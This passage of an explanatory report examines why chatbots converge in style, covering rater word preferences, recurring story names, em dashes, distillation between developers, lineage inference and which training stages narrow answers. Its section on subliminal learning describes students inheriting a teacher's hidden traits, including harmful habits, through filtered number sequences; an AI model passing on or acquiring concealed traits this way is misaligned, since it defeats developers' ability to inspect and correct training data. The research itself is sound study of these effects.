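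Other problems were much larger. Training made the judges more sensitive to length and to the order of the stories. When asked which story was "more creative", Zephyr's fine-tuned model chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87 percent of the time.

Developers usually build reward models from existing language models, so a reward model may inherit some of its preferences from pretraining. The agreement between base models and the four preference datasets is consistent with this. The OLMo 2 base model also favored the more predictable story, by about 2.5 points on an average pair. But Zephyr's base model did not, so inherited preferences may differ between model families. *Artificial Hivemind* found that reward models track people's ratings less well when answers are about equally good, so in those cases such preferences can more easily decide which answer scores higher.

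### Whether raters like "delve"

Words that chatbots use far more often than people do are a good test of the shared-preference view. A preference for typical text would only make rare words rarer, so if judges caused the overuse, they must like these words for some other reason.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for words ChatGPT overuses in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They listed 50 words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious cause such as a new virus variant. Then they had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new ones from the summaries. It overused 21 of the 50 words, including "delves", "underscores" and "surpasses". These words were far less common in older abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's versions, so the model probably didn't learn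 to overuse them from pretraining text.

A follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), compared a small Llama 3.2 base model with its tuned version. Both continued the same 9,853 abstracts, whose original endings served as the human baseline. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model to 125 in the tuned one. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51, though 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in the whole sample. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the human authors did.

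The overuse therefore appears somewhere between the base model and the finished chatbot. Juzek and Ward attribute it to preference optimization because nobody had linked supervised fine-tuning to overused words. That assumption is no longer safe, since "serendipity" became OLMo's favorite word during fine-tuning. Comparing only the base model and the finished chatbot can't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of preference optimization.

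They also tested whether raters prefer the overused words. From 25,000 abstracts written by the tuned model, they selected 30 pairs. Both abstracts in a pair described the same research at similar length, but one used many of the overused words and the other used few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workers who rate chatbot answers, and kept 4,039 ratings after removing careless ones. Participants chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4 percent of the time.

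Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their test treats every rating as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs and there were only 30 pairs in all. Their other analysis, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The 95 percent interval is roughly 49 to 55 percent, so it includes 50 percent, which would mean no preference.

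If the preference is real, it could make a word very common, even though it is so small that raters could hardly notice it in themselves. A 52.4 percent win rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. With β at 0.1, one round of training would multiply the odds of the wordier version by 2.6, and five rounds would multiply them by about 120.

The details fit less well. When the version with more overused words included "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6 percent of the time, even though "nuanced" had the largest increase of any word. In the 2024 study, 201 participants in India also tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. They slightly preferred the other abstracts with overused words, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Juzek and Ward suspect that participants had already learned to associate "delve" with AI. If so, experiments run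 after a word becomes notorious can't show what raters thought of it when they trained the models.

### Where a taste for these words might come from

One popular explanation for chatbots' overuse of "delve" is dialect. After journalists noted that companies hired raters in Africa, some people suggested that the word is more common in the English of countries such as Nigeria, and that raters there had rewarded normal usage. Juzek and Ward's 2024 study found no support for this in the International Corpus of English, which covers many national varieties. But most varieties have only about a million words in the corpus, too few to measure rare words reliably.

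The raters' age may also explain the overuse. Raters tend to be young, and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Training may have sped up a change in the language that was already under way among younger writers.

The rating task could also be responsible. Raters who skim unfamiliar text may treat words like "intricate" as a sign of quality, because checking the content takes longer. This explanation fits convergence best, since any company with hurried raters would reward the same words, wherever it hired them. Dialect would explain convergence only if companies hired from the same places. Juzek and Ward leave all three possibilities open.

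### Elias and the lighthouse

Character names provide stronger evidence of displacement. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, give the full results of the Cornell experiment with 20,000 stories. They gave five simple prompts, such as "Write a story.", to small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Eighty-eight percent of the stories contained at least one of eleven words, which included "lighthouse", "keeper", "Elias", "Mara" and "Elara".

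News reports overstated the result when they said that two-thirds of the stories featured a lighthouse keeper called Elias. Two-thirds contained at least one of the words "lighthouse", "keeper" and "Elias". Elias appeared in 26.5 percent, and a lighthouse in 51 percent.

Even so, these rates are far higher than in human writing. The name Elias appeared 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories and 2.7 times per million in a collection of novels published between 2007 and 2021. Its rate in amateur stories on Reddit was similar to that in the novels. In the fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data, the rate was 4 per million, so ordinary amplification of patterns in the training text is unlikely to explain the difference.

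OLMo 3's post-training data comes closer, with 53 uses per million words in its stories. Hamilton and Mimno found at least one of the eleven words in 3,053 of the 78,958 stories. The share rose from 3.0 percent in the fine-tuning data to 8.0 percent in the preference optimization data and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement learning data. They think all current models have probably used the same preference data, which would explain why models from four companies all put lighthouses in their stories.

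That step is still a guess, because only the Allen Institute's data is open. The count is also incomplete. For pairs of answers, Hamilton and Mimno looked only at the preferred story. If the rejected stories mentioned Elias just as often, the pairs would not have specifically trained the model to favor the name. Counting the names in the rejected stories would help settle whether the judges' choices were responsible.

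Hamilton and Mimno also suggest a different kind of shared preference. Many of the post-training stories involve copyrighted characters or adult content, which companies train their models to avoid. An old lighthouse keeper is one of the safer remaining choices. The similarity would then come from what companies are afraid of publishing, and raters' taste in stories would have little effect.

The models draw on a common pool of names, but their favorites differ. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages and found that the favorites depended on both the model and the language. When nothing was done to vary the names, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name about 7 percent of the time. Lists of forbidden names led the models to new favorites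 and more than halved the share of names that real people have. The tendency to reuse a few names seems to be more general than the preference for Elias.

### Dashes and contrasts

Many readers treat frequent em dashes as a sign of AI writing, but some developers' models use them far more than others. For *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had twelve models write 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, with and without an instruction to use plain prose and no formatting. The table lists some of the results.

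| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words | With the plain-prose instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |
| Eight published human essays | 3.2 | |

The human figure is an average over authors whose rates ranged from 0.3 to 17, so even GPT-4.1 was within the human range. The samples were also small, with ten or fewer essays per model and condition.

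Freeburg theorizes that models learn to use dashes as dividers from web pages written in Markdown, a simple formatting language, and that preference training then strengthens or weakens the habit. It weakened the habit in the one model family where Freeburg could compare training stages. A Llama base model used four em dashes in about 8,000 words, and its tuned version used none. Others have proposed that the dashes come from nineteenth-century books, or that raters associate them with educated writing.

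Whatever caused chatbots to overuse dashes, developers seem able to control it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that the company adjusted the number of dashes in ChatGPT's answers in response to users' preferences. If all raters shared a taste for dashes, every company's models should have ended up using them, including Meta's. Dashes are better evidence that each developer's choices matter, as they did with OpenAI's goblins, than that raters share the same preferences.

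The construction "not X but Y" is probably more widespread. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes an industry study by Druck and colleagues, who compared 10,000 web articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles that nine recent models wrote on matching topics. The models' articles repeatedly defined things by contrasting them with something else. GPT-6 Astra used corrective phrases, a broad group that includes "not just" and "rather than", about 12 times as often as people did.

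The habit also appears in models' Mandarin, where *Not X, but When* (2026) examines it and considers biased evaluators as a possible source. According to both papers, the construction is often appropriate, for instance when a reader actually believes X. A judge who sees one such sentence may reasonably find it clear and emphatic, so the construction could win comparisons even if no judge wants it in every paragraph. No experiment has yet tested raters on it the way Juzek and Ward tested them on single words.

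### Telling chatbots apart by style

Despite their common habits, chatbots are easy to tell apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave several models the same prompts and trained a classifier to recognize which model had written each answer. It was highly accurate for many combinations of models. Shuffling the words in each answer hardly reduced its accuracy, so it must have relied mostly on word choice. Even the first few tokens of an answer helped identify the model.

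*Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) summarizes work in which these fingerprints persisted under different prompts and, in some cases, after paraphrasing or translation. *Antislop* (2025), which presents a tool for removing overused phrases, builds a separate list for each model by comparing that model's writing with human text.

A classifier needs only small differences that occur reliably, so high accuracy doesn't mean that the models differ much. Two chatbots could both compare time to a river in nine answers out of ten and still be easy to identify if one began with "Certainly" and the other didn't. The result is consistent with Qiu and colleagues' earlier finding that models make similar points in different words.

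Nik Khah and Bahreini's stories give a rough idea of how much style different model families share. For each story, the researchers measured how much more familiar it was to a family's fully trained model than to that family's base model. The two families' measurements had correlations of 0.68 on OLMo 2's stories and 0.80 on Zephyr's, which points to a shared chatbot style. But when they subtracted the other family's measurement, about two-thirds of the change over OLMo 2's training remained, as did a little under half of the change over Zephyr's. Training seems to give each family a substantial amount of both shared and distinctive style.

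### Why people complain about words that raters rewarded

If raters did favor these words, one reason many users still dislike them is that raters and users see different things. A rater usually compares two answers to one prompt and then moves on to another. "Delve" may make a single answer sound thoughtful, and the rater has no reason to penalize it for appearing in a hundred other people's answers that day. Regular users, however, see the word repeatedly. Because the reward applies to one answer at a time, it doesn't account for repetition across conversations, and training can push a slightly preferred word into every answer where it fits.

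The people who criticize these words may also differ from the people who rate chatbot responses. Juzek and Ward note that most criticism of "delve" has come from richer countries, while many raters live in poorer ones. Some of the annoyance is probably also about authorship. Once readers associate a word with chatbots, they may dislike it even the first time it appears in a text, because it suggests that the writer didn't do the work.

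Complaints can eventually affect training. Raters who tire of a word will start to mark it down, as Juzek and Ward's participants may have done with "delve", and developers can intervene directly. GPT-5.4 used about a seventh as many em dashes as GPT-4.1. Conventional metaphors are less likely to draw complaints, because each user sees only a few and can't tell that other users got the same ones.

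## Training on another developer's model

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate answers collected from an existing model, the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this as a legitimate method that companies routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. When the teacher belongs to a competitor, the student can pick up the results of that competitor's training choices, even if the two companies use different raters and pretraining data.

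To the student, the teacher's answers are simply data. Fine-tuning minimizes the average of −log p(y) over those answers, where p(y) is the probability the student gives to answer y. That average has two parts:

average of −log p(y) = entropy of the teacher's answers + KL(teacher‖student)

The student can't change the first part, so training pulls its distribution toward the teacher's. Suppose the teacher is the invented chatbot whose share of river metaphors rose from 60 to 97 percent over six rounds of preference optimization. With enough examples, a student that starts at 60 percent will end up near 97 after a single stage of fine-tuning, without any judges. As with chatbot text in pretraining data, a researcher who studied only the student might attribute the change to the data when it came from another model's optimization.

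The examples can also be less varied than the teacher's full range of answers, because developers may sample at a temperature below 1 or keep only answers that pass a check.

But distillation can also make a student more varied than its teachers. The judges at the two invented companies disagreed, leaving one chatbot with the river in 97 percent of its answers and the other with it in 7 percent. If a third company trains a chatbot on equal numbers of answers from both, that chatbot uses the river 52 percent of the time. Its answers match the first teacher's 52 percent of the time and the second's 48 percent, while the teachers match each other only 10 percent of the time. Copying has therefore made the three companies' chatbots more alike on average.

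A teacher can also pass on its preferences when a developer uses a competitor's chatbot as the judge in preference optimization. The chatbot grades the student's answers, and the developer trains the student toward high grades. The student moves toward what the teacher rates highly, even though it isn't trained on the teacher's own answers.

### Lineages that developers have published

Training on another developer's model is best documented for open models, because their developers name the models they used. According to the developers' technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), two models supplied the fine-tuning answers for the reasoning version of OLMo 3. QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, wrote many of the solutions in mathematics and code, as well as the answers to prompts with precise formatting instructions. DeepSeek-R1 answered the ordinary chat and safety prompts. These made up only about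 180,000 of the 2.27 million examples, but they most resemble the open-ended requests that chatbots tend to answer alike.

The preference stage used another teacher, Qwen3 32B. The developers found that further fine-tuning on its reasoning made their model worse, so they paired Qwen3 32B's answers with deliberately poorer ones and used DPO to train their model toward the better answer in each pair. Although DPO is a preference optimization method, the student here learns what separates Qwen3 32B's answers from bad ones, which may have little to do with what people like.

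OpenAI's models had a smaller role in the reasoning version of OLMo 3, for which GPT-4.1 wrote test cases to check code. They had a larger role in the version that answers directly. Karouzos and colleagues list GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 among the sources of its fine-tuning data, and GPT models also judged some of its preference pairs. An American nonprofit therefore trained OLMo 3 partly on the output of models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. That training could explain a resemblance to all three companies' models even if the four developers don't have similar raters.

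DeepSeek has documented distillation between two of its own models. V3-0324 kept the base model of the original V3 but changed the later training, which DeepSeek's release notes say included distilling R1's reasoning into the chat model. In the One-Word Census, V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories. Its average surprisal was 1.61 bits, compared with 1.92 for R1, so its answers were slightly more conventional. The census didn't include the original V3, so it can't show how much the distillation contributed to these results.

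A model can evidently learn from another model's text and still give varied answers, depending on the rest of its training. DeepSeek V3.2 descends from V3-0324 and also has model-written reasoning in its ancestry, but it gave eight identical answers in only 7 categories and had the third-highest surprisal of the 105 models, at 3.23 bits. The gap between V3.2 and V3-0324 shrank to about half a bit when Parikh requested temperature 0, so the later training mostly spread out V3.2's answers and changed its most likely answers less.

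### Lineages in dispute

Commercial developers rarely name the other developers' models they train on, and many providers forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. Most public information about copying between companies therefore comes from accusations. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its chatbot Claude to improve their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, extended the accusation to seven companies and gave much larger numbers.

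| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | What the company allegedly wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million, May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July | Reasoning, coding, use of tools |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | Coding, use of tools |
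| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Reasoning, grades for reinforcement learning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | Reasoning, judgments of other models' answers |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | New answers to its own users' requests, judgments of quality |

The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic had earlier published a smaller figure for Alibaba, 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, which Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* discusses.

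*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes skeptical commentators who responded to the February accusation by pointing to Anthropic's own use of other people's work, including the books behind its $1.5 billion settlement with authors. Critics mostly didn't dispute the facts of the accusation.

In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, answered that Fable 5 had become public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15, which left two weeks to train a new model. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that several AI experts called the accusation political or reckless. They said that US officials had offered no justification and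 that a model's outputs aren't copyrighted.

Another Moonshot executive, Huang Zhenxin, had already denied in an interview that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its performance to an original architecture. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), a Chinese news report on the interview, adds that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3 on other grounds, accepted that distillation couldn't account for its performance. China also rejected the claims and said that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026).

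Xian's objection is a good answer to the claim about Fable 5, but it doesn't address the earlier allegation about 3.4 million exchanges or the later one in September. The September allegation is that Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests on to Claude, mostly to the Opus models, and saved at least some of the answers for training. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on September 30.

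Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and favors tighter export controls on chips for China, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its evidence comes mainly from account and traffic records that outsiders can't check. These records could establish that a company collected answers, but they are weaker evidence that it used those answers to train a particular model. Anthropic also claims that Alibaba used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

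If the figures are right, they are large enough to matter. Alibaba's alleged total of exchanges is more than 60 times the number of examples used to fine-tune OLMo 3's reasoning version, though a single coding task can take many exchanges. The effect on style, such as the metaphors a chatbot uses most, is less clear because the alleged campaigns concentrated on reasoning and code. Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can improve abilities that the copied exchanges barely cover. Style might spread in the same way, and training on two reasoning models reduced OLMo 3's variety on creative tasks too.

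The September report also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes showed customers Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude in one ten-day period. A researcher whose prompts were forwarded would record a strong resemblance between Kimi and Claude that had nothing to do with how Kimi was trained. DeepSeek reportedly selected requests from coding tools, so short questions such as those in the census seem less likely to have been affected.

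Even if every allegation is true, copying by Chinese companies can't explain why American chatbots resemble each other. In the census, models from the leading American developers had an average surprisal of 1.54 bits, compared with 1.59 for those from Chinese developers. The ten most conventional models include ones from Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. None of the allegations is against an American company, so distillation would explain this resemblance only if American developers had also trained their models on one another's outputs, deliberately or through the web and shared preference data.

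### Inferring descent from answers

Without training records, researchers have to look in a model's answers for signs that it was trained on another model's output. The most popular sign is that the model names the wrong developer as its maker. When DeepSeek V3 came out in December 2024, TechCrunch reported that it often identified itself as ChatGPT. Many people took this as evidence that DeepSeek had trained it on ChatGPT's answers.

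If another developer's model calls itself ChatGPT, its training data included text in which an assistant uses that name, but that text may have come from the open web. In 2023, xAI's chatbot Grok refused a request, citing OpenAI's policies. Igor Babuschkin of xAI said the web was full of ChatGPT's outputs and the company had picked some up by accident.

A chatbot that names itself correctly may still have been trained on another developer's model. *Olmo 3* describes removing training examples that mentioned other model developers and adding 290 prompts about the model's own identity. Any company can do the same, so checking for a wrong name will mostly catch careless developers. Removing the teacher model's name also leaves its style, word choices and opinions in place.

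A second approach builds family trees from answers, much as biologists build them from genes. In *PhyloLM* (2024), Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri gave models the same openings and compared the probabilities of their continuations, using a similarity measure from population genetics. For one prompt, where P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities that two models give to answer y, it is

similarity = Σ P(y)Q(y) / √(Σ P(y)² × Σ Q(y)²)

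The numerator is the chance that the two models' answers match, and the denominator adjusts for how repetitive each model is. The resulting trees reproduced known relationships among more than 100 open models. Bruckner's *One token is enough* (2026), a newer study that Parikh mentions, recovered documented model families from single-token answers to trivial prompts.

These results show that related models are usually more alike than unrelated ones, but similarity alone doesn't establish that one model descends from another. A tree-drawing method will produce a tree for any set of models, including models that became alike because their developers used the same web pages or hired similar raters. Common answers also dominate the similarity measure. If two models each name oak 95 percent of the time, but one otherwise names maple and the other willow, their similarity is 0.997, even though the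 only answer they share is the one nearly every chatbot gives.

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to measure distillation in two ways. They used adversarial prompts to make models contradict the facts about their own identity, and separately scored how closely the models' answers resembled GPT-4o's. Most of the well-known models they tested seemed heavily distilled. The exceptions were Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao.

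The second score can't distinguish copying from convergence, because shared data or preferences would also make a model resemble GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues found higher degrees of distillation in base models than in tuned ones. This result is easier to understand if the scores partly reflect chatbot text in the pretraining data, rather than only fine-tuning on a teacher's answers.

A watermark would give much stronger evidence. The teacher's developer uses a secret rule to favor certain words, too slightly for readers to notice, and then checks the suspected student for the same bias. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that training on watermarked text can be detected with high confidence when as little as 5 percent of the training text is watermarked. Similar preferences alone wouldn't reproduce the secret pattern, but a student could have picked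 it up from watermarked text on the web. The method works only if the developer added the watermark before anyone copied the answers.

### The family test in the One-Word Census

Shared rare answers are better evidence that two models are related than shared common ones. Two chatbots that both answer "oak" could have learned it from many different sources, but a long list of shared unusual answers is harder to explain by chance. Parikh therefore tested whether models share answers other than the most common one, starting with all 5,460 pairs of models.

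It is hard to know how many unusual answers two unrelated models should share by chance. Two models that often avoid the most common answer will sometimes give the same alternative. A test that compared each pair with randomly chosen partners flagged 259 pairs, but many of these matches may be coincidental. A separate test that accounted for how often each model avoids the most common answer flagged 515 pairs, led by related models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. But models also differ in how common their alternatives are. The second or third most common answer made up 82 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's alternatives, compared with 18 percent of Phi-4's. When Parikh accounted for both differences, no pair stood out.

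Some models could still be related, because a pair shares few rare answers over 96 categories and the test could easily miss a real connection. Parikh pooled the pairs within each family, such as all the GPT models, to gain statistical power. Rarer matches counted for more, on the same logarithmic scale as surprisal.

Parikh then simulated what would happen if relatives shared only general habits. The simulation replaced each answer with one drawn at random from the same rank group (top, second or third, or lower). In the real data, 56 of the 93 models with relatives in the census had a member of their own family as their closest neighbor. The simulations averaged 43, with a standard deviation of 2.2. That average is high because relatives tend to avoid common answers to a similar degree. The 13 extra cases are too many to be due to chance, and they show that relatives also share particular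 rare answers.

Each family in the census is one developer's product line, and its models may share pretraining data, raters, fine-tuning examples and sometimes weights. The result is therefore consistent with inheritance from older models, but it can't show which of these they inherited, and it doesn't test whether models inherit from another company's models. Researchers could pool pairs of alleged teachers and students in the same way, such as Claude and Qwen, and check whether they share more rare answers than Claude and a model that isn't alleged to have been trained on it.

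Similarity within model families also explains little of the overall agreement. When Parikh compared each model only with models outside its family, the ranking of the 105 models by conventionality hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.993.

### Traits that don't show in the text

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that a student model can also pick up traits that its teacher's output doesn't seem to contain. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. After filtering out everything except numbers, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the sequences. The copy then named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with harmful habits picked up some of those habits too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations,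 such as 666.

Such transfer seems to depend on the teacher and student starting from the same weights, or very similar ones. Training Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano had no such effect. Among the pairs of different models that Cloud and colleagues tried, transfer was reliable only between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which they understood to share a starting point. If it worked between any two models, a company's model could pick up the tastes of a competitor's model from mathematics solutions alone, and no filter on the text would reliably prevent it.

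A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Let the teacher's weights be the shared starting weights plus a small change d, which includes the trait. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J records how the output responds to each weight. One step of training toward the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

s = ηJᵀJd

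where η (eta) is a small positive step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

d · s = η‖Jd‖²

which can't be negative. Whatever the input is about, imitating the teacher never moves the student against the direction that gave the teacher its trait, and usually moves it along that direction. If the student has different starting weights, its own J replaces one of the two in the calculation and the output gap is no longer Jd, so nothing guarantees a positive overlap. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small step, so the argument is only a guide to what happens over a long training run.

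The condition makes hidden transfer most plausible within a company. DeepSeek built R1 and V3-0324 on the same V3 base, so distillation between them could have passed on more than the reasoning text shows. Hidden transfer is also possible when a developer builds on another's open weights and distills from a related model. It is a poor explanation for similarities between Claude and Qwen, or between OLMo 3 and DeepSeek-R1, because their developers pretrained them separately. Distillation can still pass visible habits between such models, such as frequent use of the word "serendipity", but developers can search the text for those.

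### What each explanation predicts

Each of the four explanations, acting alone, would lead to different results. Distillation and shared data are the hardest to tell apart because both allow a model's answers to narrow during supervised fine-tuning. If shared data is responsible, fine-tuning on answers written by people should bring out the same favorite responses as fine-tuning on answers written by chatbots. If distillation is responsible, the favorites should change with the teacher model.

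| Explanation | Which stage narrows answers? | Does similarity grow with each generation? | Do opinions converge? | Can the change be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated optimization | Preference optimization and reinforcement learning, a little more each round | Repetition within each model grows; similarity between companies grows only if their rewards agree | Only where companies' rewards favor the same side | Yes, by restarting from the original weights with fresh human data; harder the longer the habit has built up |
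| Shared data | Pretraining sets the favorites, and fine-tuning brings them out | Little, unless the data become more alike or contain more chatbot text | Yes, toward views that are common in the shared text | Largely, with prompts that bring out other parts of the base model |
| Shared preferences | Mainly preference optimization | It rises as training toward judges gets stronger, and can reverse if their tastes change | Yes, toward views that judges reward | Yes, with different judges or a reward for variety |
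| Distillation | Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, or preference optimization if the teacher is the judge | It grows if companies copy the same few models, and changes abruptly when they switch teachers | Yes, toward the teacher's views, where its answers express them | Partly, by retraining on answers from many sources |

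## Which stage of training narrows the answers

If a model's answers narrow while it learns to imitate examples, the cause is probably the examples rather than optimization, which is the likely cause if the narrowing happens later, while the developer trains the model toward a reward. Researchers can check when it happens by using open models whose developers release a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after each stage. The results mostly suggest that answers narrow during imitation, which few people expected a few years ago.

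### When RLHF took the blame

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a November 2022 post that originally had "due to RLHF" in its title, mistakenly blamed RLHF for mode collapse in text-davinci-002. According to a reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, OpenAI had instead fine-tuned that model on highly rated samples. The reply reports that text-davinci-002 collapsed more than models trained with RLHF, some of which had higher entropy than base models. But a commenter on the same post had the impression that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, was the least varied of the series.

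The case was a poor test because training only on top-rated samples combines imitation and optimization in one step. The model imitates examples, but raters have chosen which ones it sees.

Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF made a model's answers to a single prompt less varied and its answers to different prompts more alike, according to a summary by Karouzos and colleagues. A survey, *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), lists low entropy as a characteristic of RLHF models. Later studies disagreed about which stage was responsible. Some attributed repetitive stories to DPO, while others attributed repetitive reasoning to supervised fine-tuning. None of them separated the effect of the training method from the effect of the data developers used with it.

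### Three lines of OLMo 3

Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the two with 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, all trained from the same base model. The Think line, which reasons before answering, learned from two teacher models during supervised fine-tuning and then went through direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning. The Instruct line, which answers directly, went through the same stages but with examples from a broader set of sources. For the six RL-Zero models, the developers skipped the first two stages and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

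The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt, usually with 500 prompts per task. The 15 tasks included stories, summaries, mathematics, code and conversations about contested topics. They measured variety mainly by the average embedding distance (one minus similarity) between a model's answers to the same prompt, so a lower distance means more repetition within that model. The average distance was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the finished Think model and 0.11 for the finished Instruct model.

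The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss of variety in both full lines. But the Instruct figure is hard to interpret, because the developers started that line from the Think checkpoint that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. That checkpoint had lost 62 percent of the base model's variety, and further fine-tuning on the broader Instruct data restored 24 points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the mix of sources, but they acknowledge that retraining a collapsed model may also have an effect. Fine-tuning the base model directly on the Instruct data would separate the two effects.

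The order of the stages also matters, since a stage can only remove variety that earlier stages have left. DPO removed about a tenth of the remaining variety in the Think line and more than a third in Instruct. If DPO had come first, it might have removed a much larger share of the total.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO |
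|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | −56 | −6 | −49 | −9 |
| Contested topics | −75 | −3 | −65 | −11 |
| Difficult requests from real users | −52 | −2 | −61 | −2 |
| General instructions | −56 | −7 | −47 | −15 |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | −70 | −8 | −20 | −53 |

Most of DPO's effect on Instruct came from tasks like the last one, along with mathematics, reasoning about code and factual questions. On open-ended requests, where people worry most about homogenization, supervised fine-tuning had a far larger effect than DPO in both lines. The results for the two lines aren't independent. The broader data restored only a little variety to the stories (from 0.24 to 0.28, compared with 0.54 in the base model), so Instruct may have inherited most of its loss of variety from Think.

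### How much reinforcement learning was tested

The 93 percent for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't narrow a model's answers. The training changed most of these models very little, so it couldn't have narrowed their answers much. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model's first answer was right 56 percent of the time, and the RL-Zero models scored between 50 and 61 percent. An AI judge preferred the RL-Zero models' stories to the base model's only about half the time.

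More worryingly, some RL-Zero models did lose some variety. One, trained on code for longer than the others, raised its first-try success rate on a programming test from 2 to 67 percent. Its answers as a whole stayed varied, but its correct solutions were closer together than those of the finished Instruct model (0.07 against 0.09). On general instructions, three of the six RL-Zero models lost between 44 and 51 percent of the base model's variety, while the other three lost almost none. The AI judge preferred the answers of the model trained with general rewards to those of the base model 77 percent of the time. That model lost the most variety, although its effective number of distinct answers, a related measure, fell only from 2.2 to 2.0.

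Reinforcement learning also narrowed Instruct's answers to the school mathematics problems, removing variety equal to 37 percent of the base model's. It hardly affected Instruct's stories, which it did not specifically reward. These results suggest that reinforcement learning narrows answers mainly where the reward strongly affects them. They don't show what much more reinforcement learning would do to ordinary conversation.

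### Mistakes, stories and contested questions

Some variety is lost because training corrects errors, which doesn't hurt users. For example, a model that gave ten different wrong answers to a sum will vary less once it learns the right one. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety a second time on six tasks with checkable answers, counting only the correct ones. If the correct answers had also become more alike, the narrowing went beyond the removal of errors.

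The share of the drop in variety that came from real narrowing depended heavily on the task. It was 83 percent on instructions with precise constraints, 57 to 64 percent in mathematics, and 38 percent and less than 10 percent on two programming tests. Most of the variety lost on the programming tests was therefore mistakes.

Nobody can split the loss this way for stories, because stories have no answer key. The AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time, so some of the lost variety was probably bad writing. Yet the wording became more varied. The Think line's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a measure that counts distinct phrases, while their average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

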